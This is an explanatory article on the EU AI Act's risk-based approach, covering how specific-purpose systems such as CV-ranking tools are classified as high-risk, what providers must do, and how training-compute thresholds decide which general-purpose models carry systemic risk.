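# Risk-based regulation of general-purpose and specific-purpose AI, and whether AGI-level capabilities need different rules

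## What risk-based regulation is and why general-purpose AI complicates it

Risk-based regulation makes rules stricter as the harm they address becomes more likely or more severe. The European Union has applied this approach to artificial intelligence in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which the European Commission, in *AI Act*, calls the world's first comprehensive legal framework on AI.

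The Commission drafted the Act with single-purpose products in mind, such as software that ranks job applicants. While lawmakers were negotiating, developers released models that could rank applicants, write code, draft contracts and answer questions about chemistry. The lawmakers kept the original scheme and added a separate chapter for these general-purpose models. The European Parliamentary Research Service writes in *AI Act* (October 2026) that the Act "regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose" and general-purpose models "according to their capabilities".

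A risk is a chance of harm to somebody, and it depends heavily on where and how people use a system. A capability is something a model can do, even if nobody ever uses it for that. People disagree about whether regulators need to judge models by their capabilities at all, and whether that need grows as models approach the full range of human skills.

### Risk and the four levels

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but gives no formula. Engineers often multiply the two, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €1 million counts the same as a one-in-ten chance of losing €10,000. Many harms the Act addresses, such as an unfair rejection by an employer, have no agreed unit, and lawmakers sorted uses into categories by judgement.

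Ranking activities this way lets a regulator spend limited staff and money where harm is most likely or most serious, and spares people whose activities pose less risk the paperwork. It also fits a general principle of EU law, that measures should go no further than their aim requires. *Recital 26*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, ties the type and content of the rules to the intensity and scope of the risks. *Pyramid of risks* (2021), a paper by the Parliament's researchers on the draft Act, said the law would regulate AI applications "only as strictly necessary to address specific levels of risk".

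The pyramid has four levels:

| Level | What the law does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Bans the practice | Emotion recognition in workplaces |
| High risk | Allows the system if it meets the Act's main requirements | CV-sorting software for recruitment |
| Limited risk | Requires transparency | A customer service chatbot, whose users must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine |
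| Minimal or no risk | Imposes few or no duties | An email spam filter |

The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur says in *Risk levels* that the "vast majority" of AI applications present no particular risk. Its examples include spam filters, personalised product suggestions and computer games. At the top of the risk scale, the Commission counts nine banned practices. The rules for emotion recognition depend on where it is used. It is banned only in workplaces and educational institutions. Elsewhere the same technology generally counts as high-risk, and a company may sell it if it meets the requirements.

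A system's risk level depends mainly on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market, while the deployer uses it, as an employer does after buying a CV-sorting tool. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the idea of intended purpose to European product-safety law. They give the example of the geotextile, a permeable synthetic fabric that builders use to drain or reinforce ground. A manufacturer must follow one technical standard to sell it for roads and another to sell it for dams.

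A stated purpose also lets a provider estimate risk. The maker of a CV-sorting tool knows that the main danger is wrongly rejecting job applicants, and can test for this before the first sale. By contrast, Boine and Rolnick argue that the developer of a general-purpose system cannot know at the design stage whether anyone will use it in a high-risk setting, or on which population, and that the system has too many possible uses to prepare for each one.

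### Models, systems and how developers train them

The EU AI Act sets different duties for models and systems, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Under Recital 97, a model becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. For example, OpenAI built the chatbot ChatGPT, a system, on GPT-3.5, a model.

The law is less precise about models. Article 3 defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model", the broader term on which that definition depends. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) report a similar imbalance elsewhere. They screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and collected 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms and 43 of models. For today's neural networks, they propose a working boundary in which the model consists of the trained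 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and their architecture, and the system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts.

That boundary can determine who is held responsible for a harm. In the Chinese AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues recount, a court convicted the developers of a chatbot application of producing obscene material. It held them at fault because components they had added around the model had elicited the output. Italy's data protection authority faced a different problem in 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT over the collection and use of personal data to train the underlying model. It allowed the service back after OpenAI added disclosures, but changes to the service could not remove whatever personal data the model had already absorbed.

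A second distinction, between specific-purpose and general-purpose AI, comes largely from how the systems are trained. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers build specific-purpose systems almost exclusively by supervised learning. The developer starts with a task and a set of examples with known answers. For a hiring tool, these might be past applications, each labeled with whether the employer hired the person. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Because the task was defined before training, it is clear what to test. The developer runs the model on examples held back from training and counts the errors.

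General-purpose models begin with self-supervised learning, in which the developer hides some of the words in a vast body of text and trains the model to predict them. The hidden words serve as the right answers, so nobody has to label the data, and it can run to trillions of items. To predict missing words in arbitrary sentences, the model has to form an internal representation of language, which is also useful for tasks that nobody trained it to do. GPT-4 could play chess, though badly, and Boine and Rolnick think it probably picked up the game from descriptions in its training data. Another company can then fine-tune such a model, or train it further for a particular job, without knowing how the original developer built it, whereas a new use for a specific-purpose model usually requires building a new model.

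Training method is still a poor legal test. Wang and colleagues mention BERT, a language model trained by self-supervision that does not produce fluent new text. Recital 97 also lists reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, among the typical methods. The definition in Article 3 depends instead on what the model can do. The model must show "significant generality" and competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Neither phrase sets a numerical threshold, which is one reason the Commission also looks at the amount of computation used in training.

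### Applications and capabilities as targets

Lawmakers can base AI rules on what people use a system for or on what a model can do. An application-based rule covers a particular use, such as screening job applicants. Anyone who sells software for that use must comply, whether the software is a simple formula or a large language model. A capability-based rule covers any model with a particular ability, such as giving a novice real help in building a weapon. The model's provider must comply even if it sells the model as a writing assistant.

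Wang and colleagues prefer rules for specific-purpose AI to rules for general-purpose models. Specific-purpose tools for hiring, lending and tenant screening raise much the same concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability, so one set of rules can cover them. The uses of a general-purpose model raise very different problems. A children's story may be unsuitable for its readers, a legal brief may contain invented facts, and generated code may have security holes. A rule for the whole model can't address each of these problems, so regulators rely on features such as size or training computation. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

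Rules that target a technique also encourage companies to evade them by switching to another technique. EU law on genetically modified crops singled out recombinant DNA technology, and seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. Wang and colleagues think the risks of these methods may be as great or greater.

They do accept rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, when rules about use are impractical and the benefits of the rule exceed its costs. The danger must also be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself. They mainly have in mind catastrophic or irreversible harm, because a penalty after the event would come too late.

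How often those conditions hold depends on how much a stated use reveals about possible harm, which is sometimes very little. Boine and Rolnick cite researchers who took an open-source drug-discovery model, reversed the part that steered it away from toxic molecules, and obtained 40,000 possible chemical weapons. That model was specialised, so specific-purpose AI can also have dangerous capabilities that its stated purpose doesn't reveal. But a drug-discovery model has one obvious dangerous use close to its intended one, and a chemist could name it in advance. A general-purpose model has many more dangerous uses, and its provider will learn about some of them only after release.

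An AI system has AGI-level capabilities (from "artificial general intelligence") if it can match skilled humans across most cognitive tasks and, in most uses of the term, also act for long periods without supervision. A model can fall well short of this and still be general-purpose under the Act, since it may perform many tasks competently but most of them less well than a skilled person.

### How the Act came to regulate both

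In a white paper of February 2020, the Commission proposed judging an AI application by its sector and intended use. Boine and Rolnick argue that controversies of the preceding years had shaped that choice. The best known concerned COMPAS, a program American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. Rules about use suited COMPAS because it was a statistical formula with five or six inputs and a single purpose.

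The formal proposal of April 2021 kept this design, although OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose, in June 2020. Researchers have since used a large language model to reproduce COMPAS scores, so a general-purpose model can do the job that the drafters had in mind.

In the EU, the Commission drafts laws, and the Parliament and the Council (which represents national governments) amend and adopt them. In November 2021, the Council introduced an amendment under which general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Even if a provider could have met the definition of intended purpose by stating a broad one, that would not have helped much, because the high-risk list covers specific uses and "general assistance" matches none of them.

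ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the gap hard to ignore. The Council's text of December 2022 placed duties on general-purpose systems, while the Parliament's text of June 2023 placed them on the underlying models. Boine and Rolnick, writing before the final deal, thought either addition would fit poorly in a law built around end uses. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for models. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

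Implementation then fell behind schedule. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that providers of high-risk systems were to follow, and governments were slow to set up national authorities. Lawmakers responded by amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

Sources disagree about when they adopted it. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives 29 May 2026, but the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) puts the Council's vote on 29 June. The June date must be right, because the Parliament did not vote until 16 June, as confirmed by the record of its resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Negotiators reached the provisional agreement on 7 May, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital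 omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The final text is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July.

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. Lawmakers added that chapter late, but it took effect more than two years ahead of the high-risk rules, which were at the centre of the original proposal.

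The amendments also changed how much intended purpose matters. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes the provider's stated purpose more decisive for safety components, one of the routes to high-risk status. Intended purpose matters less under its new ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Since 2 December 2026, the ban has covered systems intended to produce such material and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it and whose providers lack adequate safeguards. A company that sells an image generator for advertising can therefore break the law because of what its users can make with it, if it lacks adequate safeguards.

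## How a specific-purpose system is classified and regulated

Article 6 of the AI Act determines which specific-purpose systems count as high-risk. The provider applies it before the first sale, so classification depends on what the system is for rather than any record of harm. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the article step by step but do not bind courts or national authorities. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after its legal deadline. The final version is due at the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026).

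Suppose a company sells a tool for ranking job applicants. An employer uploads a job description and several hundred CVs, the tool gives each applicant a score, and a recruiter reads the applications starting with the highest score.

### From stated purpose to high-risk status

The tool must first be an AI system, which Article 3 defines as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A scoring model that learned from past applications does this, but a filter that removes every applicant without a nursing licence probably does not, because it only carries out a rule that a person wrote.

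The company then states the tool's intended purpose. The Commission reads the instructions, contracts, sales material and technical documents together, and gives little weight to a disclaimer in one that the others contradict. If the terms of service excluded recruitment while the sales page showed a ranked list of candidates, the tool would still be high-risk. The Commission takes the same approach to general-purpose systems without clear limits on their use.

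That purpose can make a system high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex I, a list of EU safety laws for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. A system qualifies if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's compilation of the amended text, shows that Article 6 now excludes AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar ends, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, lift software that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component, but software that shortens waiting times normally is not.

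The 2026 amendments also changed how the Act applies to AI in machinery by moving the machinery regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to products in Section B and take effect only through the product's own legislation.

The ranking tool is not part of a regulated product, so the company turns to the other route, Annex III. This annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed within each area are high-risk. Under employment, the annex lists AI for recruiting or selecting people, including AI that filters applications or evaluates candidates. The European Commission's first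 example is an automated matching and ranking tool. Recruiters in the example can override the ranking, but the tool is still high-risk because human involvement does not change its purpose.

A small difference in use can change how a system is classified. Software that helps an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy falls outside Annex III, because only the applicant sees its advice. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), a system that grades university students is high-risk, but the same system is not high-risk in a language-learning app that leads to no accreditation.

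### The exemption for minor tasks

Some tools have a listed purpose but hardly affect decisions. Article 6(3) exempts a system if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions and leaves any change to proper human review, or prepares for an assessment. Software that schedules interviews qualifies, as does software that checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register.

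The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. A tool that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of required skills is exempt, but one that selects the skills itself is high-risk, because the selection affects who can get the job. The ranking tool meets none of the conditions. Scoring an applicant involves a value judgement, so it is more than a procedural task, and the score is already an assessment rather than preparation for one.

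A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption, even if it otherwise qualifies. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability. The exemption is meant for tools that leave the substance of a decision to people, and a profile is already a judgement about a person. An employer can therefore use an exempt tool to audit anonymised hiring decisions for bias. If the tool also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who held the interviews, it profiles them and becomes high-risk.

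Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. Before selling the system, a provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can overrule the provider's decision, and can fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a tool into parts that look harmless. If one module extracts facts from CVs and another turns them into scores, the Commission treats the combination as a single system.

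### What the provider must do

Under Article 9, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, starting by identifying those that are known and foreseeable. The ranking tool might, for example, mark down applicants with career breaks, which would put many mothers at a disadvantage. The provider first tries to remove the risk by design, perhaps by retraining the model without data on employment gaps. It adds controls for whatever it cannot remove and gives employers the information they need to use the tool safely. It must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone ranked below the top ten without reading their applications. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable", which the Act does not define.

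The provider's other main duties, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke compiled, are as follows:

| Duty | What the provider of the ranking tool must do |
|---|---|
| Data quality (Article 10) | Use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and check them for bias |
| Documentation and logs (Articles 11, 12, 18 and 19) | Describe the tool in a technical file, keep the file for 10 years, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
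| Instructions (Article 13) | Tell employers what the tool is for, how accurate it is and what could make it less accurate |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Design the tool so that recruiters can understand its limits, override its scores and stop it |
| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, declare that level, and protect the tool against faults and attacks |
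| Conformity assessment (Articles 43 and 47 to 49) | Check the tool against the requirements, sign an EU declaration of conformity, attach the CE marking and register the tool |
| Monitoring after sale (Articles 20, 72 and 73) | Collect data on the tool's performance in use, correct faults and report serious incidents |

The provider of a ranking tool carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside inspector, because Article 43 prescribes an internal check for every area of Annex III except biometrics. The provider keeps the technical file and declaration, and hands them over if an authority asks. Before the first sale, it has to file only its entry in the EU database.

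None of these requirements is compulsory yet. Lawmakers had set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The Digital Omnibus moved these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national preparations were late. Under the law, a provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the standards bodies had published one by October 2026, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

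The European Commission notes that a system on the market before the cut-off date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

### Measuring the tool's errors

Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds that it has set beforehand. Suppose the company decides that its tool may miss at most 25% of suitable applicants, overall and in each group it checks. It sets aside 2,000 applications that the tool did not see in training, half from men and half from women. Experienced recruiters mark each applicant as suitable or unsuitable without seeing the tool's scores. The tool then ranks all 2,000, and the company treats the top 400 as its shortlist. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

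| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Suitable applicants | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Suitable and on the shortlist | 170 | 130 | 300 |
| Unsuitable but on the shortlist | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total on the shortlist | 240 | 160 | 400 |

The tool leaves out 100 suitable applicants and shortlists 100 unsuitable ones, so it makes 200 mistakes on 2,000 applicants, an error rate of 10%. The error rate is the same for men and women, but the kinds of mistake differ. The tool misses 30 of the 200 suitable men (15%) and 70 of the 200 suitable women (35%). Its overall miss rate of 25% meets the company's threshold, but its miss rate for women does not.

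The company can also measure disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral procedure produces worse outcomes for one group. The tool shortlists 24% of the men and 16% of the women, so the women's rate is 0.67 times the men's. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, while the AI Act sets no figure. Differences in suitability can't explain the gap, because the recruiters judged equal numbers of men and women suitable. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If the true miss rate for women were 35%, about 19 in 20 samples of this size would give a figure between 28% and 42%. For men, with a true rate of 15%, the range would be 10% to 20%.

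The tool's task is defined, so once the recruiters have marked who is suitable, each of its choices is either right or wrong. Its inputs are limited to job descriptions and CVs, so a few thousand examples can represent most of what it will encounter. A regulator could also reproduce the count of 200 mistakes by running the same version of the tool on the same applications, provided the tool always gives the same CV the same score. For a general-purpose model, nobody can draw a representative sample of everything users will ask, and there is no agreed way to mark many of the answers.

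A system with a defined task can still be tested badly. If the company had used an employer's past hiring decisions as the right answers, a tool that copied the employer's prejudices would have scored well. Article 10 therefore requires the provider to set out what its data are supposed to measure. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the tool, because good results for engineers in Germany are weak evidence that it will work for nurses in Spain.

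To check for bias by ethnicity or disability, the company needs sensitive data that EU law normally forbids it to process. The Act makes an exception when no other data will do, provided the company restricts access to the data and deletes it once it has corrected the bias. In 2026, the European Union extended this exception to deployers and to providers of systems that are not high-risk.

The company must declare the tool's accuracy in the instructions, but it has to give results for particular groups only "when appropriate". A provider that reported only the 10% error rate would hide the test's most important finding. That choice would be hard to defend for a hiring tool, though the Act leaves the first decision to the provider.

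### Where fixed risk levels fail

The tool's legal status would be the same if the test had found no gap. Lawmakers set the risk levels in advance, and a good test result does not move a system to a lower one. The European Commission treats the four conditions in Article 6(3) as the only grounds for exempting a system from high-risk status, with no separate assessment of whether the system is dangerous. A ranking tool that missed fewer suitable women than human recruiters do would still be high-risk. So would a website's tool that ranks self-employed workers for customers, even if tests showed that it treated all the workers fairly.

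The high-risk list can also omit harmful uses. In recital 9 of the Omnibus, the European Union gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, which are not classed as high-risk but can be biased and effectively keep some groups from using public services. Wilson Sonsini point out that a system predicting who will become a victim of crime is high-risk, while one predicting whether crime will occur in a certain place is not. Yet a faulty forecast for a place could lead to repeated police checks on everybody who lives there.

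Calculating each system's risk instead would be difficult, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall show in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (August 2026). They found no official method for doing so in the Commission's documents, from its 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but both terms, and the way to combine them, can be interpreted in several ways.

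The probability of harm depends on what counts as the event. In the invented test, the tool wrongly left out 100 of 2,000 applicants, a probability of 5% per application. For an employer that receives 20,000 applications a year, the probability of wrongly leaving out at least one person is practically 100%. Severity is usually measured in money. For example, an EU court awarded one man €400 for an unlawful transfer of his personal data. But money is a poor measure of damage to free expression or democracy, so Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking such harms from less to more severe.

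The simplest way to combine the two is the engineers' multiplication, added up over every possible harmful event E. With P(E) for the event's probability and s(E) for its severity, the total is the expected risk:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

An extremely severe harm can count as a minimal risk under this formula if it is unlikely enough. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act instead puts severity first. Lawmakers began with uses that could seriously interfere with people's rights, and probability matters mainly later, for instance when a provider claims an exemption. Lawmakers also weighed the purpose of each use, which is why the ban on emotion recognition at work has an exception for medical or safety reasons.

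Gasiola and colleagues also warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider chooses whichever method gives the lowest estimate of risk. A company that collects little data about its tool may observe no harm, and could then estimate the probability of harm at zero. The argument is legal and conceptual, without data on how often companies do this. It is still a good reason to keep fixed categories, since a company can manipulate its own calculation more easily than a list in the law. If the Commission's narrow reading of Article 6(3) prevails, providers will have little room for risk hacking when they classify a system, but more under Article 9, where they judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

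### How the Commission can correct the list

The Commission must review Annex III every year. It can change the annex through delegated acts, which it adopts itself but the Parliament or the Council can block. To add a use, it has to show that the use belongs to one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as those already on the list. Under Article 7, it must consider, among other things, how widely people use such systems, what harm they have already caused, whether the people affected can opt out, and how easily someone can reverse the result. The Commission can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided overall protection does not fall. It can also change the exemption conditions in Article 6(3) if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" for doing so.

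The Commission cannot add a ninth area through a delegated act. Permit-scoring tools might fit under essential services, but lawmakers would have to amend the Act itself to list a harmful use that fitted none of the eight areas. The Commission would probably also have less evidence about such a use, because the Act does not require providers of unlisted systems to monitor their products and report serious incidents, as providers of high-risk systems must. Regulators would have to learn of the harm from complaints, journalists or researchers.

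## Which general-purpose models are covered: training compute and capability tests

The high-risk list sorts systems by use, so it cannot classify a model that has no particular use. The AI Act applies two tests to such models. A model that meets the first is a general-purpose model, and its provider has duties that mainly concern documentation and copyright. A model that also meets the second has "systemic risk", and its provider must also assess and reduce the large-scale harm it could cause.

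Both legal tests are about what the model can do. Because ability is hard to measure, a provider usually starts by working out the model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The figure is 10²³ FLOP for the first test and 10²⁵ for the second, a hundred times higher.

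### When a model counts as general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that is general, performs a wide range of tasks competently, and can be built into many other products. The definition applies whether the provider sells access to the model or offers it as a free download. It excludes models used only for research or prototyping until they are released.

Under recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a provider that builds its model into its own system and sells that system has also put the model on the market, so the rules for models apply. The recital exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Models with systemic risk, however, "should always be subject" to the relevant rules.

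The developer of a mid-sized language model cannot tell from this whether the Act covers the model. Recital 98 suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a more specific, two-part test. The Commission takes a model to be general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and if it can generate text (including computer code) or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

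The Commission chose compute over the number of parameters because compute reflects both model size and the amount of training data. It chose language because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission considers no other type of output to bring such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators are narrower, but the Commission considers them flexible enough to include.

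Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the consultation draft proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP. The European Commission raised it tenfold, to 10²³ FLOP, after deciding that some of its reference models, trained by universities and research non-profits, were unlike the models the Act should cover. The final guidelines estimate the compute of eight widely used models of about a billion parameters. The largest has 3.8 billion parameters, but its estimated compute of 7.5 × 10²² FLOP is below the threshold because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The smallest has 600 million parameters, but its estimated compute of 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP is above the threshold because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

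The test is only indicative, as some of the Commission's own examples show:

| Model | Training compute | Generates language? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of internet text | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Probably |
| Language model that cannot do a wide range of tasks | 10²² FLOP | Yes | No |
| Speech transcription model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No, if it can only transcribe |
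| Song generator that follows written lyrics | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes, as sung words | No, if it can only make music |
| Chess program | 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |

Conversely, a model that fails the test is still general-purpose if it displays significant generality and can competently do a wide range of tasks. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces this chapter, and it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

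The first test covers many models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that by July 2025 the AI research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be.

### When a general-purpose model has systemic risk

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the models.

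High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This standard rises as the technology improves, so a model that met it in 2023 may not meet it today. The European Commission confirms that the standard is not a fixed level of ability.

One of the two ways a model can enter the category under Article 51 is to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission is supposed to specify how to measure these, using tools such as benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Meanwhile, the law presumes that any general-purpose model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 and similar models already qualify, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025).

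The second way is designation by the Commission, which can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) lists the Annex XIII criteria the Commission applies, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy and its number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have wide reach. The Commission could therefore designate a widely used model that took relatively little compute to train.

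A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that it will. Because companies reserve computing power well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, so a notification can arrive before the model exists.

The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if the model is unfinished. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the danger. If a model could help somebody build a weapon but its provider has trained it to refuse, the refusals count towards the provider's duty to reduce risk but do not change the model's classification. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. A provider whose model the Commission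 has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

These rules leave a gap because a model is classified by its capabilities, but its provider's duty to notify depends on training compute. A general-purpose model that matches the most advanced models legally counts as having systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Unless the separate rule for modified models applies, its provider does not have to notify anyone until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, so the Commission would have to discover the model itself.

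The European Union's 2026 amendments to the Act replaced provisions in Articles 50 and 56 but left Articles 51 to 55, including the 10²⁵ figure, unchanged. The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, without new legislation. In July 2025 it planned to brief national governments on an update, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision.

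The European Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026 and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). In May it was still publishing the July 2025 version of its guidelines.

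### How to count the operations

For many large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about four more operations per parameter.

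Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. Training it on 17 trillion tokens uses 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the provider must notify the Commission, even though the two models would probably be almost equally capable.

A provider can also calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The European Commission uses the example of H100 chips, which peak at 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days.

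The count continues after the main run. Many developers go on to use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems in, say, mathematics or programming and learns from the attempts that score well. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes the usual six. Suppose the provider of the 15-trillion-token model has it write 4 trillion tokens of attempts and then trains it on the best 1 trillion:

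| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating the attempts | 2 × 100 billion × 4 trillion | 0.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Learning from the best attempts | 6 × 100 billion × 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 1.04 × 10²⁵ |

The extra training puts the model over the threshold. The European Commission counts all computation used to produce unpublished training data, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, it must count the computation for all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate models that score the answers. Further training by the same provider after release counts towards the same model's total, so a provider near the threshold has to keep counting.

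Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a provider that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith could have used 1.17 × 10²⁵. For models close to the threshold, classification may therefore depend on how the provider estimates compute.

### How well compute predicts danger

Regulators had good reason to expect compute to indicate ability. Caputo describes the "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction errors fall steadily as developers add data and compute. Developers can use these laws to forecast roughly how good a model will be before training it. But the laws predict how well a model guesses missing or upcoming words, and don't directly predict whether it can help with a cyberattack. Models have also gained abilities that their developers did not foresee.

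The exact figure is less well justified. Negotiators considered values from 10²¹ to 10²⁶, a 100,000-fold range, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis written just after the political deal of December 2023. A prominent paper of July 2023 had suggested 10²⁶, but only as an example of a simple rule.

Any fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out that in 2023, small models trained on more and better data could already outperform larger ones. As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, so a dangerous model can stay below the threshold. Meanwhile, chips become faster and companies buy more of them, so the threshold comes to cover models that are no longer close to the most advanced.

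Carey puts the number of models above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at about 25 in 2025, all from private companies. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably cross it in the following months. The law treats a model above the threshold that lacks high-impact capabilities as an exception. If most models above it eventually fall well behind the most capable ones, successful challenges to their classification could become routine.

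Distillation weakens the link between training compute and capability in the other direction. A developer uses a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student" to imitate it. Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the student has 20 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer adds the compute the teacher used to generate any unpublished training text, but not the compute used to train the teacher. So the student can fall far below the threshold even if it has acquired much of the teacher's ability.

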